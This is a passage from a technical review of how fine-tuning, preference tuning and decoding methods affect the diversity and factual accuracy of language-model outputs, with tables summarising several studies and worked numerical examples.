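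Annotation-anchored training tries to improve Q and leave R alone:

1. Before pretraining, another language model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and the people in it. The new model learns to write suitable tags and then the text.
2. In fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt, tags and an answer. The loss ignores the tags, so the model learns how to write an answer that fits them without learning which tags are common in the tuning data.
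3. When a user sends a prompt, the model first writes its own tags and then an answer to match. The user sees only the answer.

For example, the model might choose Baghdad as a location and then set its story there, even if the fine-tuning stories mostly take place in villages.

Springer and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned models of three sizes in this way and compared them with ordinary models trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows the semantic entropy of the models' stories.

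| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, but without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The headline result is that the method closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the fine-tuned and base models at the largest size. At the two smaller sizes, it closed 73 and 56 per cent. Diversity also improved on three sets of chat prompts.

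This training reversed the earlier pattern: models that assigned higher likelihood to the held-out answers wrote more varied stories, and more training examples increased variety. Assigning high likelihood to good answers therefore doesn't have to make a model repetitive. It does in ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the model learns the limited content of those answers along with their quality.

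Without the tags, the same models were about as repetitive as ordinary fine-tuned ones (last row of the table). Models without annotated pretraining also gained little from the method, so a developer can't simply add it to an existing model.

A controlled experiment supports the explanation. The researchers made training sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the variety of topics in the model's stories followed the variety in the data. The variety in the data had much less effect on annotation-anchored models. Changing the number of character types gave the same pattern, with hardly any effect on the anchored models.

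The method didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Across nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, the 2.5-billion-parameter models averaged 62.3 per cent with it and 62.4 per cent without. None of the nine tests measures closed-book recall as TriviaQA does, and the study includes no preference tuning. All three models are small. Some of the varied stories read oddly, such as one that describes soaring crime followed by "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

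### When fine-tuning raises diversity

If a model takes on the variety of its training data, then varied data should make a narrow model more diverse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found this in September 2026. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

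**C = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …**

Suppose people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent between three survey answers. The probability that two randomly chosen people give the same answer, called the collision probability, is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. For a model that gives the same three answers 90, 5 and 5 per cent of the time, it is 0.815. The model's collision ratio is 0.815/0.38, or about 2.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's answers are as diverse as people's.

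The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys, with each prompt describing a demographic group. Three models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level of 1. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 or more human answers, all four had median ratios within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. Small training sets could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey and recovered only with more data.

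Before fine-tuning, the Gemma models' programs varied less in structure than accepted human solutions to programming problems, and the Qwen models' programs varied more. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the model's collision probability differs from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. With a divergence of 0.01, the difference can't exceed 0.1. This limit is loose for open-ended tasks. If the target's collision probability is 0.05, the model could still repeat itself three times as often as people do. But a model can't closely match varied data and remain highly repetitive.

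This is consistent with the findings of Springer and colleagues. In both studies, fine-tuning brought the variety of a model's output closer to that of its tuning data. One study used varied answers from thousands of survey respondents, and the other used data that was less varied than the pretraining data.

Preference tuning differs because its target isn't simply the distribution of human answers. The formula for the optimum shows that a model can satisfy its objective exactly and still favour a few high-reward answers. Skobelev and colleagues accept that more preference data wouldn't remove this effect.

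### Lower likelihood and lower diversity together

DPO often makes preferred answers less likely, yet tuned models often give less diverse answers. Both can happen if the probability that preferred answers lose shifts to a few other answers.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes each of 100 stories with a probability of 1 per cent. One of the stories is the preferred answer in a training pair, and DPO reduces its probability to 0.1 per cent.

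| After training | Preferred story | Most likely other story | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other stories share the gain equally | 0.1% | 1.01% | 6.63 bits |
| One other story dominates | 0.1% | 90% | 1.13 bits |

The preferred story's log-likelihood falls by 2.3 in both cases. Entropy, which starts at 6.64 bits, barely changes in the first case but collapses in the second. The squeezing effect described by Ren and Sutherland pushes models towards the second case.

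The studies also measure different things. Shi and colleagues' result concerns variation in wording across different prompts, which need not match variation in content across repeated answers to one prompt. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's outputs were far more diverse than the base model's by EAD score (0.80 versus 0.23) but far less diverse by embedding distance (0.20 versus 0.54). *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise separates the diversity of next-token predictions from that of whole outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

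The studies also used different baselines. Shi and colleagues compared preference-tuned models with each other, whereas the Olmo 3 study compared such models with a base model. For example, if a base model's diversity is 100, one tuned version could score 35 and a lower-likelihood tuned version 45. The lower-likelihood version would be the more diverse of the two but still much less diverse than the base model.

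Shi and colleagues also started with Command R models that already followed instructions, so much of the original variety may have been lost before the experiments began. Training that stays close to such a model would preserve its lack of variety along with its knowledge. Sampling repeatedly from their checkpoints and measuring semantic entropy would show whether the lower-likelihood models regained any variety in content or only in wording.

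## When factual recall and diversity conflict

Factual recall and diversity conflict when a method makes a model's output distribution narrower on every prompt. Lowering the sampling temperature has this effect, and in reinforcement learning a loss of variety can spread from questions the model has solved to ones it hasn't. The conflict can be avoided because a model assigns separate probabilities for each prompt, so it can give one date a high probability and still spread probability across many different stories. Some methods also reduce errors with little or no loss of variety.

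### The argument for a trade-off

The argument has three premises:

1. A factual question has one right answer or a few, so a model answers reliably only if it concentrates probability on them.
2. An open-ended prompt has many good answers, so a model gives varied ones only if it spreads its probability.
3. Tuning makes a model more concentrated, or more spread out, on both kinds of prompt together.

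The premise about facts is nearly true by definition, with two qualifications. The concentration has to be on a meaning, since the wording can vary freely, and some factual questions have several right answers. Dhingra gives the example "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?", where the answer is Joe Biden or Donald Trump, depending on the date. The premise about open-ended prompts is hard to dispute.

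The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that tuning changes factual recall and diversity together. Probability theory doesn't require this, because the probabilities of all answers to one prompt add up to 1 whatever the model does on other prompts. Extra probability for "Senegal" doesn't reduce the probability of any story. For example, two models could both give the right country a probability of 0.95, while one gives each of four story ideas 0.25 and the other gives a single story idea 0.97.

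Factual recall and output diversity may be linked because the same parameters produce answers to factual and open-ended prompts, so an update meant for one prompt can change the answers to others. Experiments have to measure how large this effect is. Shi and colleagues found that higher-likelihood models scored better on trivia and wrote less varied text. This is consistent with a link, but those models differed in several ways at once.

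### What a change of temperature can explain

Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results. The table applies this to three possible answers to a factual question and four possible plots for a story.

| Prompt | Before | After | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 1.49 → 1.23 bits |
| Story | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 1.85 → 1.56 bits |

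If the most likely factual answer is right, sharpening raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 50 to 66 per cent, but it also makes the stories less varied. If the second most likely answer is right, sharpening lowers accuracy from 30 to 24 per cent.

In both cases, greedy decoding gives the same answer before and after sharpening, because the most likely answer stays the most likely. The same is true of each token, so greedy output wouldn't change. Uniform sharpening therefore can't explain the gains in factual recall that Shi and colleagues measured with greedy decoding.

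Those gains occur only when tuning changes the ranking of answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5, the right answer 0.3 and another wrong answer 0.2, and tuning swaps the first two probabilities. The greedy answer goes from wrong to right, while the entropy stays at 1.49 bits. Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning changed rankings in this way, moving correct answers up from the tail of the distribution. A model can therefore improve its recall without becoming more certain, even on the factual question itself.

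### Randomness and factual errors in sampling

Early evidence of a conflict came from a study of decoding. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) gave short prompts to pretrained models of up to 530 billion parameters and let the models continue the text. They counted a named person, place or other entity as an error if it didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. To measure diversity, they generated ten continuations of each prompt and calculated the share of four-token sequences that were distinct.

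With top-p sampling at 0.9, 33.3 per cent of the largest model's named entities were errors, compared with 20.9 per cent under greedy decoding. Diversity was 0.90 with sampling and 0.08 with greedy decoding. The gap in diversity was bound to be large because greedy decoding produces ten identical continuations, which can't score above 0.1. Sampling can add errors because a single token can make a sentence false, as when a model samples "1962" instead of "1961" for Barack Obama's year of birth.

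Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. Almost any opening is harmless, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is" only a few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers the top-p threshold with each token and resets it at the start of the next sentence. For token t of a sentence:

**threshold = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))**

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.73 for the third. It reaches its floor of 0.3 at the twelfth. These are the results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

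| Decoding | Entity errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

The version with a floor of 0.3 removed most of the errors that sampling had added and kept more than half of the diversity. It also made fewer errors than ordinary top-p sampling tuned to the same level of diversity. The number of errors therefore depends on both the amount of randomness and where in the sentence it falls.

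Further training again improved the balance between factual accuracy and diversity. Lee and colleagues trained the same model on Wikipedia sentences, each preceded by its article's title, and computed the loss only on the second half of each sentence. With top-p at 0.9, errors fell from 52.4 to 31.6 per cent, while diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.81. Greedy decoding had reduced errors by less and diversity by far more. The 530-billion-parameter model lost more diversity, which fell from 0.90 to 0.68 as errors fell from 33.3 to 18.3 per cent. The researchers suspect a trade-off between accuracy and diversity at that size.

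### How a loss of variety spreads between questions

Decoding settings affect every prompt by design, and training on some questions can also affect the answers to others. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers even to questions the model hadn't solved. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, which gets no reward signal from a question when every sampled answer is wrong. If training on one question didn't affect others, the model would keep answering its unsolved questions as the base model does, because the only other influence on them, the KL penalty, pulls it back towards the base model.

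The researchers measured the narrowing by counting the different answers the model tried on each question during training and comparing this with the count from an equal number of base model samples. The loss of variety eventually hurt the search for solutions too. With enough samples, the base model solved more of the training questions.

This is direct evidence that a loss of variety can spread through shared parameters. But the solved and unsolved questions were all mathematics problems with a single final answer. The experiment didn't test whether the loss also spreads from trivia to short stories, which would be much more surprising than spreading from one such problem to another.

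The loss of diversity also depends on which questions a developer keeps training on. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight attempts. It would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so more training on it can barely raise that chance (pass@256), but still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, call this overtraining. When they updated the model only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

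Comparing models before and after tuning can make factual recall and diversity look more closely linked than they are. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) illustrates the same statistical problem with cultural alignment, which is how well models match different cultures. Cultural alignment and diversity were negatively correlated in a pooled set of untuned and fine-tuned models, but the correlation wasn't consistently negative among models in the same tuning condition. Fine-tuning may therefore raise one quality and lower another for separate reasons.

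### Parts of a network that affect both

The strongest evidence for a link in the ranking of answers comes from *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers disabled small parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, replacing each part's output with its average, and recorded which parts, when disabled, most reduced creativity on two story-writing tests. They then disabled each of the ten most important parts while the model gave short answers to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

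Disabling several of these parts raised exact-match scores far more than disabling randomly chosen parts, of which the researchers tried 200. Decoding was deterministic, so the ranking of possible answers must have changed. Answer lengths barely changed, so shorter answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

A second experiment changed the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Glazer and colleagues averaged the activations for stories written to an unconventional brief, then subtracted the average for plain stories about the same words. Adding the resulting "creativity direction" while the model wrote made its stories more surprising and lowered its TriviaQA score. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. The creativity direction was also similar to the difference in activations between wrong and right trivia answers, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 in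 Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 would mean the same direction. A direction for positive sentiment, used as a control, had cosine similarities of −0.46 and −0.07 with the creativity direction.

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a structural property of current models, but their evidence better supports the narrower claim that some parts of these two models promote both surprising stories and wrong trivia answers. Only some of the ten parts stood out from the random controls. The creativity tests also didn't compare repeated answers to the same prompt. One measured how much the meaning changes from sentence to sentence, and a model could score well by generating the same surprising story every time.

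The researchers also applied the interventions indiscriminately, keeping the parts disabled for the whole prompt and answer and adding or subtracting the creativity difference at every token the model wrote. A model that relied on those parts for fiction but not for trivia would avoid the trade-off. Glazer and colleagues suggest building models that separate the two modes, for example by routing requests differently, so the trade-off may be avoidable even on their account.

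### Three methods of reducing hallucinations

If creativity and false statements always rose and fell together, every method that reduces hallucinations (plausible but false statements) should make a model less creative. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected this result and didn't find it. They tested three methods:

- **Chain of Verification (CoVe):** the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
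- **Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa):** at each step, the decoder subtracts the token scores of an early layer from those of a later one, which favours tokens that gain support as the network processes the text.
- **Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG):** the system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt.

The table shows approximate changes on two benchmarks, compared with the same model without the method. NeoCoder has programming problems and measures the share of techniques in a model's solution that don't appear in a set of human solutions. CS4 has prompts for stories with up to 39 constraints and measures how varied the stories' wording is.

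| Method | NeoCoder | CS4 stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Llama 1B up to +12.5%; Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B +2 to +4%; Mistral 7B −3 to +2% | Llama 1B and 8B +5 to +8%; Mistral 7B +2% |
| DoLa | Llama 1B −2.5 to −1%; Llama 8B and 70B and Qwen-Coder 7B −1 to −0.5%; Mistral 7B −2.5 to +3%, mostly negative | Llama 1B down to −8%; Llama 8B and Mistral 7B −3 to −2% |
| RAG | Llama 70B up to +3%; Llama 8B down to −5%; the others between −3 and +2.5% | Not tested |

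CoVe tended to raise these scores, DoLa lowered them slightly, and RAG had no consistent effect. The proportion of correct solutions that met the constraints hardly changed. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's questions lead the model to consider alternatives, and that DoLa subtracts early layers that help with creative output. In their probes, activity in early layers predicted creative solutions better than activity in later layers.

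Many of the changes are small. Both benchmarks test creativity, so the experiment relies on earlier work for the claim that each method reduces false statements. NeoCoder's measure of unusual techniques also gives credit to programs that don't work. The RAG results provide little evidence about factual recall because RAG supplies facts from outside the model, and the retrieved coding tutorials often didn't suit the problems. Still, the opposite results for CoVe and DoLa are evidence against a fixed tradeoff between accuracy and creativity, and the effect on creativity seems to depend on how a method reduces errors.

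### Four tuning methods on the same model

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured factuality and diversity in the same tuned models, which few studies do. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions and then trained it further with DPO and, separately, with three other methods:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that works with a reward model.

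- **ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss and uses no reference model.
- **KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

For instructions, factuality is the share of answers that an AI judge considered at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. For summaries, it is the share that a classifier found supported by the original text. Diversity is the average of three measures across 16 answers per prompt: EAD, embedding distance, and a test of whether one answer implies another. Each cell shows diversity, then factuality, at temperature 1.

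| Training | Prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval | Harder instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.469, 74.0% | 0.536, 60.5% | 0.498, 75.8% | 0.391, 75.8% |
| PPO | 0.480, 77.6% | 0.536, 58.9% | 0.498, 75.4% | 0.416, 80.5% |
| DPO | 0.474, 76.5% | 0.522, 66.2% | 0.490, 85.0% | 0.394, 81.2% |
| ORPO | 0.485, 77.6% | 0.559, 62.1% | 0.509, 81.1% | 0.377, 80.9% |
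| KTO | 0.459, 79.7% | 0.500, 66.9% | 0.496, 85.8% | 0.408, 80.5% |

KTO seems to show the trade-off between factuality and diversity. It had the highest factuality on all three instruction sets and the lowest diversity on two of them. ORPO doesn't show the trade-off, since it scored higher than fine-tuning alone on both measures on all three sets. On summaries, the four methods had nearly the same factuality but differed in diversity.

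Small gaps in the table may not be meaningful, because the judge's factuality ratings matched people's in only 77.6 per cent of cases. Averaging three diversity measures also hides a difference between them. By embedding distance alone, every method except ORPO made answers less varied than fine-tuning did. The judge's factuality score depends on how complete an answer is and how good the reference is, so it isn't a test of recall.

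Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 had a large effect on diversity and a small one on factuality. On prompts like those in training, DPO's diversity rose from 0.152 to 0.474 and its factuality fell from 77.9 to 76.5 per cent. On the other two sets of instructions, DPO's factuality rose slightly. Janiak and colleagues report no decline in factuality, but their scores for summaries fell for all five trained models, by 1.6 points for DPO and 7.2 points for fine-tuning alone.

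Lee and colleagues' pretrained models, by contrast, made many more errors when sampled. Janiak and colleagues suggest that temperature has less effect on tuned models because they are overconfident, but it clearly did change the text. The tuned models may have concentrated their probability on particular facts while spreading it across different wordings, as a model must to be both accurate and varied. A judge that compares whole answers might also miss a small increase in wrong dates.

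### A theoretical limit on accuracy and breadth

A mathematical result suggests that some tension would remain even with unlimited training data. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) models learning as a game in which a program receives valid strings from an unknown set and must produce new ones. A string outside the set counts as a hallucination. The program has breadth if it can produce every valid string it hasn't received.

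Suppose the program has seen 4, 16 and 64. The hidden set could be the powers of four, the powers of two or all even numbers. The number 256 is safe because it belongs to all three, but a program that outputs only such numbers will miss most of the hidden set if that set is all even numbers. Outputting 6 adds breadth, but it is an error if the set contains only powers of two or four. With only these three candidates, the program could start with the narrowest set that fits and widen it when a new example falls outside it. But Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most infinite collections of candidates, no program in a large class, which includes next-token predictors, can eventually stop making errors and still cover the whole hidden set.

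The limit disappears for any countable collection if the program also sees labelled examples of invalid strings. For example, a program told that 6 is invalid can rule out the even numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues infer that feedback in post-training could reduce hallucinations without narrowing output as much. However, many rejected answers in preference pairs are acceptable and only worse than the preferred answer, so they are not examples of invalid strings.

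The theorem's standard is also much stricter than that of users, who don't need a model that can write every possible story and may tolerate an occasional error. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), it is still an open question how much breadth a model could gain if a certain rate of errors were allowed.

### Judging variety by task

A single diversity score treats a new plot and a wrong date as the same kind of variation. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, propose deciding first what ought to vary. They divide requests into eight categories, five of which appear here:

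| Request | What should vary between answers |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing of substance |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Which correct answer the model gives |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the result |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Tell me a riddle. | Creative elements, such as theme and tone |

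To check whether this matches people's intuitions, the researchers had 22 people judge whether the answers in 105 pairs differed meaningfully. The people hadn't seen the categories' rules, but their judgments had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those of AI judges that knew the rules. The correlations with people's judgments were 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary.

Jain and colleagues then applied the categories to sampling. The model classifies the request and receives an instruction for that category to vary only what should vary. On questions with one right answer, higher temperatures and general requests for different answers produced about two distinct answers in five attempts, at most one of which can be right. With the category's instruction, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer every time, while their answers to creative prompts became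 more varied than with the general instruction. With the right prompt, the same parameters can therefore produce consistent answers to one request and varied answers to another.

The method depends on the model recognising the task. The commercial models classified about 85 per cent of requests correctly, compared with only about half for the open models.

Jain and colleagues also argue that the usual trade-off between diversity and quality may come from poor measurement. For GPT-4o, the trade-off was large when measured with a vocabulary score and a general reward model, but very small with measures adapted to each task. This is suggestive, but the researchers changed the diversity and quality measures at the same time, and the new quality score is a five-point scale that could miss small drops. The comparison leaves out questions with a single right answer, where a conflict between diversity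 and factual accuracy would be easiest to see.

Dhingra adds that one task can call for different amounts of variation at different levels. Programs, for example, can differ in their code as long as they give the same correct result. Dhingra's framework shows where a task's demands conflict but, as Dhingra acknowledges, not how to resolve the conflicts.

### Biographies and history essays

Biographies are difficult for any scheme that classifies whole prompts as factual or creative, because their dates and names have to be right while their wording, structure and emphasis can vary. In principle, training can reduce variation in the facts with little loss of variety overall. In a 200-token biography, for example, 10 tokens might carry facts and have an average entropy of 1.5 bits, while the other 190 average 1 bit. If training cuts the entropy of the factual tokens to 0.1 bits, the average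 for the whole text falls only from 1.025 to 0.955 bits.

Better recall can even increase variety, because a model that recalls few facts has to repeat them or make some up. If a model reliably recalls eight facts about Newton, there are 28 ways to select six of them for a short biography. With twelve facts there are 924 ways, and the facts are accurate in every case.

In practice, it is hard to identify the tokens that need certainty. Factual-nucleus sampling relies on position, lowering its probability threshold as a sentence proceeds. This works for "Newton published the *Principia* in 1687" but not for "In 1687, Newton published the *Principia*", where the date comes while the threshold is still high. Tuning on preferences between whole biographies doesn't identify the tokens that need certainty either. If the preferred text has both the right date and a conventional opening, training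 may reinforce both.

History essays combine fixed facts with interpretation. An essay on the causes of the First World War must date the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to 28 June 1914, but historians disagree about how much weight to give to alliances, nationalism or German policy. A model that always blames the alliances could be accurate in every detail and still give readers a narrow view. However, Jain and colleagues warn that a careless request for variety could lead a model to misrepresent historical events. People also agree less about what counts as a real difference between such essays. In the same study, annotators' labels matched 85 per cent of the time on encyclopedia-style requests, compared with 99 per cent on questions with one right answer.

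Accuracy scores for such texts can improve because the model makes fewer claims. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to distinguish true from false statements in Hindi, then had it write biographies. The share of correct claims rose from 41.3 to 42.3 per cent, but the average number of claims per biography fell from 12.7 to 11.7, and the number of correct claims from 5.3 to 4.9. The model had become more factual by the usual measure, but its readers would have learned slightly less, and it had fewer true details from which to write a different biography.

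## Training and decoding methods that try to keep both

Several methods make tuned models' answers more varied at similar or higher measured quality. They change which answers form a preference pair, what the loss or reward favours, or how the decoder chooses tokens. Their developers mostly measured quality with a reward model or a win rate. None of the papers reports a score on closed-book questions, so the evidence that these methods reduce the trade-off is much stronger for writing than for factual recall.

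### Preferring unusual answers

When developers run DPO on a model's own answers, they usually pair the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss but chose the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, has four steps for each prompt:

1. The model writes a pool of answers.
2. A reward model scores each one.
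3. Answers close to the highest score form one group, and answers close to the lowest score form another. A setting called ρ fixes how close they must be, as a percentage of the range of scores.
4. The most unusual answer in the high-scoring group becomes the preferred answer, and the most ordinary one in the low-scoring group becomes the rejected answer.

An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, its words are rare in the pool, or another language model selects it as unusual. The example below uses probability, with ρ at 25 per cent. Scores run from 0.1 to 0.9, so the high group starts at 0.7 and the low group ends at 0.3.

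| Answer | Reward | Probability | Role in DPO | Role in DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | Preferred | – |
| B | 0.85 | 0.01 | – | Preferred |
| C | 0.50 | 0.05 | – | – |
| D | 0.15 | 0.10 | – | Rejected |
| E | 0.10 | 0.02 | Rejected | – |

DivPO may also avoid some of the squeezing effect because the answers it rejects are common. The added negative log-likelihood term instead makes the preferred answer more likely, whether that answer is rare or common.

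In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 10,000 short profiles, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. For each field, the researchers divided the number of different entries by the number of correctly formatted profiles, then averaged the three results.

| Training | Diversity | Correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% |
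| DPO, new pairs at every step | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, new pairs at every step | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The 45.6 per cent in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows. DPO did especially badly with new pairs; with fixed pairs, DivPO led by only about 25 points. Comparing DivPO with the untrained model understates the gain, because a model that produces fewer valid profiles has fewer chances to repeat itself. The figures imply about 1,400 different first names before training and 5,200 after DivPO with new pairs. The validity check tested only the format, so a made-up city would have passed.

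In another test, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30 per cent, DivPO's lists had 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4 per cent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. DivPO's lists contained 58 distinct words and had the same average reward.

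The 74.6 per cent gain is in the diversity of these word lists, although the abstract calls it a gain in story diversity. When the untuned Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, DivPO's advantage over DPO at the same setting was 15 per cent.

Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on these open-ended tasks and did not test the model on factual questions. DivPO could cause errors on factual prompts, where rare answers are often wrong. If a model usually dates Newton's *Principia* to 1687 but sometimes to 1686, and the reward model scores both answers highly, DivPO selects the wrong date, 1686, as the preferred answer. A developer could avoid this by using DivPO only on open-ended prompts.

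### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

Shi and colleagues suggested adding a term to the loss that keeps entropy from falling. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give developers direct control over entropy. They start from the KL penalty, which combines two quantities:

**KL(π ‖ π₀) = cross-entropy − entropy**

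Cross-entropy is low when the reference model would also be likely to write the tuned model's answers. Ordinary preference tuning gives both quantities the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues' method, called Soft Preference Learning (SPL) in the paper, gives entropy its own weight, α:

**Objective = average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy**

For stored pairs, the corresponding loss is:

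**Loss = −log σ(α[log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] − β[log π₀(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)])**

When α equals β, this is the DPO loss. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, with 80 per cent of raters preferring one of them. At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at these probabilities:

| α | Probability of the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO) | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
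| 1 | 80% |

Whether 80 per cent is the better result depends on why the raters disagree. The model represents them fairly if they have different tastes, but DPO's exaggeration is useful if the minority got a fact wrong. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about random errors, noting that raters disagree 37 per cent of the time in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and that much of this disagreement may be noise.

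Raising α works like applying a temperature to whole answers instead of single tokens. The two kinds of temperature give different results, for example, when a model chooses opening A with probability 0.6 and opening B with probability 0.4. Opening A has two possible endings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and opening B has one.

| Answer | Original | Token temperature of 2 | Whole-answer temperature of 2 |
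|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| A, second ending | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Token temperature puts B ahead of the answer that was originally most likely. Whole-answer temperature flattens the probabilities but keeps their order.

The researchers tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on the dialogue dataset and compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. SPL balanced diversity and quality better than DPO with temperature changes on all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures. On six of the pairings, it also beat every other sampling method they tried. In a separate experiment on school mathematics, SPL outperformed DPO by 10 per cent on hard problems when the models had 128 attempts, but DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

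Slocum and colleagues also tested knowledge, using MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy was similar to DPO's, and slightly higher when α was a little above β. Little change is expected, because the optimum raises every DPO probability to the same power, which doesn't change which option is most probable. Sampling would still give the right answer less often. If there is one wrong answer and DPO gives the right one a probability of 0.9, setting α to twice β lowers that probability to 0.75. Both tests were also multiple-choice, so the models only had to recognise the right answer, not recall it.

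### Multiplying quality by difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward in GRPO to quality multiplied by diversity. The method, DARLING, uses a classifier to identify which answers to a prompt have the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

The table shows the effect on four jokes about programming, two of which use the same pun on "bug". The quality scores are invented. The last two columns show how far each reward is above or below the group's average.

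| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Product | Lead, quality only | Lead, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bug" pun | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| "Bug" pun again | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| A different good joke | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| A different weak joke | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.35 |

Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured diversity with NoveltyBench, which counts how many answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. They measured quality with AlpacaEval win rates, using GPT-4o as the judge.

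| Model | Training | Different answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | None | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

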